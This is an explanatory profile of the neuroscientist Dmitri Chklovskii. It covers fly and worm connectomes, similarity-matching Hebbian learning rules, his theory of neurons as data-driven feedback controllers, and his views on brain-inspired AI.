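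Mi1 and Tm3 were still the largest inputs, with 35% and 16% of the synapses onto T4. But Takemura and colleagues could not reproduce the shift between them, the most striking result of 2013. They didn't quite refute it either, because the Tm3 cells had branches that extended outside the block, which made the cells' positions hard to measure.

The new map also showed inputs that the first had mostly missed. Mi9 supplied 13% of T4's synapses, and two previously undescribed types, CT1 and TmY15, together supplied about 15%. Many of these contacts lie at the edges of T4's dendrites, outside the column the first study had focused on. Mi9 connects at the tips of the dendrites, Mi1 and Tm3 along the middle, and three probably inhibitory types at the base, so a T4 cell gets excitation and inhibition from different points in the scene. Takemura and colleagues concluded that the wiring could support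 either model, or both.

So the first map had the main cells right, but the mechanism was probably wrong, or at least badly incomplete. Sources disagree about how much credit the map deserves. *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system* (2025) says the early reconstructions of T4 and its sister cell T5 transformed the field and started a decade of experiments. *Connectomes*, a 2026 review, describes motion detection in the fly as an insight from before connectomics and gives physiology much of the credit. The two accounts can be reconciled, since experimenters needed recordings to learn how the circuit works, but the map gave them a short list of cells to record from. Chklovskii made a similar point in 2013 when he said that a full map also shows which cells are not involved.

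### Bigger maps and a smaller insect

Fly maps have since grown much larger. According to *Polyadic synapses introduce unique wiring architectures in T5 cells of Drosophila*, the map of a female fly's brain has about 100,000 neurons and 100 million synapses. In 2025 Janelia and its partners completed a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with about 166,000 neurons, more than 400 times as many as in the 2013 map. Chklovskii had left Janelia eleven years earlier, but the work grew out of the programme he started.

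His own recent anatomical work has instead turned to an animal small enough to map whole. *Megaphragma viggianii* is a parasitic wasp about a fifth of a millimetre long, and nearly all the neurons in its adult brain have lost their nuclei. In 2025 Anastasia Makarova, Chklovskii and colleagues published a cell-by-cell reconstruction of its entire compound eye, which has 29 facets, compared with roughly 750 in a fruit fly's. The paper is mainly about how small an eye can be and still work, and it doesn't address what the brain computes.

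### The hydrogen atom of neuroscience

Physicists learned much of quantum mechanics from hydrogen, the simplest atom. Chklovskii told Middlebrooks that he had expected *C. elegans* to be the hydrogen atom of neuroscience, and that his group would discover the real principles once they had its connectome. They analysed it "to death", with every method they could find. They made statistical discoveries, some of which others later repeated in mammals, but he doesn't think they made any real progress on how the worm computes or produces its behaviour. Middlebrooks brought up the common gibe that neuroscientists have had the worm's full wiring diagram for years and still can't explain the worm, and Chklovskii called it a fair criticism.

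He explained that the worm has a tough skin under pressure, so it is hard to insert an electrode without bursting the animal. When his group did its analysis, there were hardly any recordings to compare with the diagram. There are many more now, but most track calcium, only an indirect sign of voltage.

A deeper problem is that a neuron in the worm may not act as a single unit. A vertebrate neuron sends one signal to all its targets. Most worm neurons have no clear division into axon and dendrites, and their input and output synapses sit on the same branches. Calcium imaging has shown that separate parts of one neuron can do different things at the same time. Two arrows leaving the same point in the wiring diagram may therefore represent different signals, and one worm neuron may function like several vertebrate ones.

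Worm neurons also signal without synapses, by releasing chemicals that drift to other cells. Biologists have begun to chart this "wireless" network, and Chklovskii considers it at least as complex as the wired one. He thinks it matters less for some questions about larger brains, because diffusion is slow over long distances. Recalling a memory or coordinating a movement has to happen too quickly to rely on diffusion, though forming a memory may be slow enough.

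Better tools should gradually make recording easier, but the other two objections would apply even to a perfect wiring diagram. Chklovskii expects brains with spiking neurons to be easier to interpret, since a spike spreads through the whole cell and makes it hard for one neuron to send several messages. But the fly's motion circuit suggests that separate signals within a neuron needn't prevent a wiring diagram from being useful. CT1 is a single giant cell with a small, regular cluster of branches in every column, and Takemura and colleagues treated each cluster as a separate unit because its connections looked local. They could do this because they had the cell's shape and the position of every synapse, which a plain list of connections leaves out.

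The fly project also had a much better question. Biologists had been debating two specific models of motion detection for decades, could guess what T4 cells did from where their axons went, and had genetic tools for targeting particular cell types. In the worm, Chklovskii's group had a diagram and hoped that a theory would emerge from it. Varshney and colleagues called their work "hypothesis-generating" and wrote that a wiring diagram is probably necessary for understanding a nervous system but may not be sufficient.

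Chklovskii thinks neuroscience is missing a level of description. An engineer can model how electrons move through a computer chip, he told Middlebrooks, but understanding what the chip does requires thinking in terms of logic gates and registers. Neuroscience has no agreed equivalent. The connectomes did give him one strong hint about where to look, because they showed that nearly every neuron, even in the worm, sits in loops that carry its output back to its input.

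## What does he work on now, and what does he say about AI?

At the Flatiron Institute, Chklovskii is looking for the level of description that he thinks neuroscience lacks, the brain's equivalent of logic gates. He leads a group there and is also a research associate professor at NYU Grossman School of Medicine, according to his Simons Foundation profile. The group wants to understand how the brain analyses the stream of data from the senses, and hopes that this will help people build artificial neural systems and treat mental illness. As of November 2026, the Simons Foundation's *Computational Neuroscience* page lists six research fellows in the group (Agnish Kumar Behera, Xuehao Ding, Philip Kidd, Arthur de Oliveira, Aviv Ratzon and Ruo-Yu Shang) and two research scientists (Erik Schomburg and Kazunori Shinomiya).

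### Matching similarities

Much of the group's theory starts from the hypothesis that neurons respond more similarly to similar stimuli than to different ones. From about 2014 Chklovskii, Cengiz Pehlevan and others turned this into similarity matching, a learning objective that asks for outputs whose pairwise similarities match those of the inputs. Write each input as a column of numbers and put the columns side by side in a matrix X, then do the same for the outputs in a matrix Y. XᵀX is then a table of the similarities between every pair of inputs, and YᵀY is the same table for the outputs. The network should choose the Y that minimizes

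‖XᵀX − YᵀY‖²

which is the sum of the squared differences between the two tables. With fewer output neurons than inputs the match usually can't be perfect, and the best outputs keep the directions in which the inputs vary most.

Each entry in the tables compares two different moments, so the network would seem to need a memory of every input it has ever received. But a real synapse has access only to the activity of the two neurons it connects. Earlier networks often had learning rules that worked within this limit, but *Why do similarity matching objectives lead to Hebbian/anti-Hebbian networks?* (2017) points out that researchers had mostly postulated those rules rather than derived them from a goal.

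The derivation begins by multiplying out the square. One term depends only on the inputs, which the network can't change. The other two look like sums over pairs of moments, but they can be rewritten using simple averages over single moments. Let Wᵢⱼ be the average of output i times input j, and Mᵢₖ the average of output i times output k. At each moment the best output y for an input x then satisfies My = Wx. A network can reach it if W carries the input forward and M acts as inhibition between the output neurons. To keep the averages up to date, the synapses change a little after every input:

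ΔWᵢⱼ = η(yᵢxⱼ − Wᵢⱼ)

ΔMᵢₖ = η(yᵢyₖ − Mᵢₖ)

where η is a small number that sets the speed of learning. The first rule is Hebbian, after the psychologist Donald Hebb, because a connection gets stronger when its two neurons are active together. The second is anti-Hebbian. Inhibition grows between outputs that are active together, which pushes them to respond to different things. Both rules use only the activity of the two connected neurons and the present strength of the synapse.

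So a single objective leads to rules that neuroscientists already found plausible. This doesn't establish that brains optimize that objective, since another might lead to the same rules. Chklovskii's group later acknowledged that several attempts to stack the networks in layers had failed to produce richer features.

### A neuron that steers its inputs

Similarity matching, like the older theories of efficient coding, treats neurons as devices that turn inputs into outputs. Chklovskii told Middlebrooks that such theories work well for the early stages of sensory processing but fail deeper in the brain, where neurons help to produce actions. They also leave out the feedback loops he had seen in the connectomes, some only one to three synapses long.

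*The neuron as a direct data-driven controller* (Moore, Genkin and colleagues, June 2024) presented his alternative. It proposed that each neuron is a feedback controller, a device that observes a system and acts to drive it towards a desired state. The system is the rest of the feedback loop, which includes other neurons and sometimes muscles, the outside world and the sense organs.

Engineers usually design a controller from a model of the system. In the simplest case the model is

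xₜ₊₁ = axₜ + buₜ

where x is the state, u is the controller's action, and a and b are constants. To bring the state to zero in one step, the controller should choose u = −(a/b)x. But a real loop has many variables, most of them hidden from the neuron, and a and b become tables of numbers. The controller has to estimate them from past data, work out the hidden state from partial observations, and then calculate an action, which involves multiplying and inverting matrices. Chklovskii doubts that a neuron could even represent such a model, and he thinks this is why nobody had proposed the idea before.

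Direct data-driven control computes control signals from past observations and actions without first building a model of the system. It relies on a theorem by the control theorist Jan Willems and his colleagues. If a system is linear, any weighted sum of its past trials is also something the system could do. The controller therefore looks for a weighted sum that starts in the present state and ends in the desired one, and takes its action from that sum.

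Suppose a neuron has only two past trials. From state 1, action 0 led to state 2, and action 1 led to state 3. The state is now 1 again and the target is 0. Give the first trial a weight of 3 and the second a weight of −2:

- present state: 3 × 1 − 2 × 1 = 1
- next state: 3 × 2 − 2 × 3 = 0
- action: 3 × 0 − 2 × 1 = −2

The neuron should therefore choose action −2. This is the correct action for the system behind these trials, which has a = 2 and b = 1, but the calculation didn't use either number.

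The method fails if the trials are too alike. If the neuron had chosen action 0 both times, both trials would have gone from 1 to 2, and no weights could make them start at 1 and end at 0. A controller that has learned its task has the same problem, because its action is always the same multiple of the state, so each new trial is a scaled copy of the others.

Moore and colleagues showed this in a simulation. Their controller learned to hold the state at zero, and at step 25 they changed the constants of the system. Nothing happened at first, since the state was already at zero. When they nudged the state by 0.2 at step 55, it swung far from zero and often became unstable. Adding random noise to the actions, with a variance of one millionth, let the controller keep learning and recover. Too much noise would spoil the control. They suggest this need for variety is one reason the brain is so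 noisy.

### The evidence so far

The theory's most interesting result is about spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), the learning rule that made the two-way connections in rat cortex so puzzling. A neuron that follows the data-driven method doesn't have to remember its past trials, because a few running sums are enough. Moore and colleagues found that, apart from a positive divisor, the best synaptic weight is

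Σ uₜxₜ − c Σ uₜxₜ₊₁

where c is Σ xₜxₜ₊₁ divided by Σ xₜ₊₁². In the two-trial example, the first sum is 1, the second is 3 and c is 5/13, so the result is −2/13. The divisor is 1/13, which gives a weight of −2, the same answer as before.

Here x can represent the spikes that arrive at a synapse, and u the neuron's own spikes. An incoming spike just before the neuron fires increases the first sum, which strengthens the synapse, while one just after increases the second, which weakens it. Usually c is less than one, so the weakening is smaller, as it is in experiments. The weakening half of STDP had long puzzled Chklovskii, since a spike can't have caused another that came before it. But in a loop, the later spike may result from the neuron's own spike, and so carry information about whether the neuron's action worked.

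Chklovskii told Middlebrooks he hadn't known beforehand that the theory would account for STDP, which makes the result more persuasive. But the simple formula covers only two time steps, so it gives the direction of the changes but not the full curve that experimenters measure. The theory also implies that the timing window should match the time a signal takes to go round the loop. Chklovskii pointed to synapses in the cerebellum with a window of around 100 milliseconds, which might belong to longer loops. A proper test would have to measure the loops as well.

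Moore and colleagues also reanalysed recordings from five kinds of neuron in blowflies, fruit flies, salamanders, mice and rats. They estimated how each neuron's output depended on its recent inputs and on its own recent spikes. Both relationships changed with the statistics of the input. Efficient coding predicts only the first change, whereas a controller has to keep track of its own actions. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because they fitted the relationships to the data without calculating what they should be for an optimal controller. Also, three of the five kinds were sensory neurons, while the theory is mainly about neurons beyond the early senses.

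Another piece of evidence comes from experiments that inject current into a neuron. The neuron spikes at almost exactly the same times on each trial when the same fluctuating current is repeated, but its timing varies a lot when the current is constant. The usual explanation for the variation is random noise in the neuron's ion channels. Moore and colleagues suggest that a constant input makes the neuron's recent history look alike, which leaves a data-driven controller with nothing to learn from. They propose testing this by adding very small fluctuations to the current and checking whether the timing becomes more consistent, as they predict mathematically.

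They call each of these explanations circumstantial but say together they strongly support the theory. In the abstract of his 2024 talk *Neurons as Feedback Controllers*, Chklovskii went further and described the explanations as "validating our theory." In the February 2025 interview he was more careful, calling the idea "still a hypothesis" and saying nobody had done a decisive experiment. That seems fairer, since neuroscientists knew about most of these phenomena before the theory existed.

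### The missing experiment and the missing goal

Chklovskii's favourite test is to cut the loop while disturbing the neuron as little as possible. Genetic tools can block only the neuron's output synapses, which is less crude than silencing the whole cell. The neuron still receives inputs and fires, but its spikes don't affect other neurons. He suggested trying this on a place cell, a neuron in the hippocampus that fires when an animal is in a particular spot. If the neuron is a controller, its preferred spot might start to wander, and might settle again once the synapses are unblocked.

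Middlebrooks pointed out that brains have a lot of redundancy, so the experiment might show nothing even if the theory were true. A positive result could also be ambiguous, because blocking the synapses would alter the rest of the circuit and therefore the neuron's inputs, and a neuron that merely adapts to its inputs might change too. The experiment would be more convincing if the theory predicted how the preferred spot should move, not just that it should move.

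Such a prediction is difficult because nobody knows what state a neuron steers towards. Every feedback loop has to avoid runaway activity, but a brain whose only goal was stability would "just lie down and die", as Chklovskii put it. Moore and colleagues add that many different controllers would keep a loop stable. According to Brain Inspired's *BI 119 Henry Yin*, the neuroscientist Henry Yin has a broader complaint that control theories of the brain usually treat the target as supplied from outside, when the brain generates it. Middlebrooks raised this with Chklovskii, who said he had no full answer. The unknown goal is probably the theory's biggest gap, because a theorist who is free to choose the goal can explain almost any behaviour.

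Chklovskii also doesn't know how billions of controllers, each with its own goal, would work together. He compares them to people in a market economy, with genes setting the rules.

Related work by others is also theoretical. *Toward Neuronal Implementations of Delayed Optimal Control* (2024) found that different circuits could produce the same optimal control of a simple muscle system, so only recordings from the neurons could show which one an animal uses. *Spiking neurons as predictive controllers of linear systems* (2025) cites the controller proposal and describes how spiking neurons could perform this kind of control, but it doesn't test whether real neurons do.

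### Back to the senses

Chklovskii's group has partly avoided the problem of the unknown goal by returning to sensory neurons. A neuron in the retina gets little quick feedback about its effects, but it can still learn how the outside world changes. In *Neurons as Detectors of Coherent Sets in Sensory Dynamics*, Pughe-Sanford, Ding and colleagues (2025) proposed that such neurons group stimuli by their futures or their pasts. For example, two marbles close together near the top of a ridge, but on opposite sides, will roll into different valleys, so the most useful thing to know about each is which side it is on. For a standard model of noisy signals, Pughe-Sanford and colleagues showed that a neuron can find this out by checking whether a weighted sum of its inputs is positive or negative.

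This might explain why many visual neurons come in pairs, with one responding to increases in light and the other to decreases. The theory also predicts that some neurons anticipate the future while others look back at the past. Pughe-Sanford and colleagues think that known pairs of cell types in the visual and olfactory systems fit this description, although they are interpreting older data.

In 2026 the group built a network out of similar units, described by Qin, Pughe-Sanford and colleagues in *A Network of Biologically Inspired Rectified Spectral Units (ReSUs) Learns Hierarchical Features*. They trained it without backpropagation, the standard method in AI, which sends errors backwards through a network to adjust its connections. Nobody has found a biological mechanism for backpropagation. Each unit instead learns the weighted sum of its recent inputs that best predicts its future ones,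 and passes on only the positive or the negative part of that sum.

They trained two layers on natural images moving past a row of simulated light sensors. In the first layer, one unit learned a running average of brightness and others learned its rate of change, much like the neurons just behind a fly's light-sensitive cells. A unit in the second layer responded more strongly to motion in one direction, as the fly's T4 cells do. Most of its connections had the same sign as the corresponding ones estimated from the 2017 connectome.

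This is a good use of the wiring diagram because the network learned its connections from images, and Qin and colleagues could then compare them with real ones. But all the training images moved in the same direction, and the model left out the neurons between the first layer and T4, including Mi1. The group has since built a three-layer version that learns from motion in both directions. Qin and colleagues say they don't yet know whether the method works in much deeper networks. They hope to eventually combine the method with the controller theory.

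### His views on AI

Chklovskii has argued for several years that AI could learn more from neuroscience. He was one of many co-authors of *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, by Zador, Escola and colleagues (2023). NeuroAI research uses neuroscience to build AI, and AI to understand brains. He criticizes the artificial neuron, which descends from models of the 1940s and 1950s, adds up its inputs at a single moment, and has no internal memory or feedback. In the abstract for a talk in the Simons Foundation's *Flatiron Institute Seminar Series*, he called the similarity between artificial and biological networks "largely superficial".

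He also thinks a better model of the neuron might change how AI learns. In a November 2025 post, chklovskii.bsky.social (2025), he wrote that a model simple enough to use but detailed enough to match recordings and connectomes "could supplant backprop". Small networks that detect motion are limited evidence for such a large hope.

He is nevertheless enthusiastic about present-day AI. In February 2025 he told Middlebrooks that he used ChatGPT every day and was "in awe of this technology". He thought nobody would have predicted it five years earlier. Moore and colleagues also acknowledged its help with wording and grammar. When Middlebrooks asked why AI researchers should pay attention to his work, he answered, "They don't have to," and said companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic were doing well without it. He didn't discuss AI safety or governance in the interview, and he isn't known for public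 statements on either.

His argument for brain-inspired AI is about the longer term. If the goal is to equal or exceed human intelligence, he said, the brain is "the only path for which we have the existence proof." He said other approaches might also work or might be a dead end. He contrasted the brain, which runs on 20 watts, with the data centres that companies want to build near nuclear power stations.

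The brain proves that human-level intelligence is physically possible, but not that imitating neurons is the easiest way to build it, or that the details Chklovskii cares about are the ones that matter. Comparing one brain's power consumption with a data centre's is also the wrong way to measure the gap in energy use, because a data centre serves huge numbers of people. There is still a real gap, since a brain running at 20 watts uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours over 20 years, and training the largest AI models takes far more.

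AI has advanced quickly since the interview, mostly without the changes he recommends. Qin and colleagues wrote that current models lack long-horizon planning, but by late 2026 AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The dead end he warned about looks less likely than it did in early 2025, although his point about energy is still somewhat convincing.
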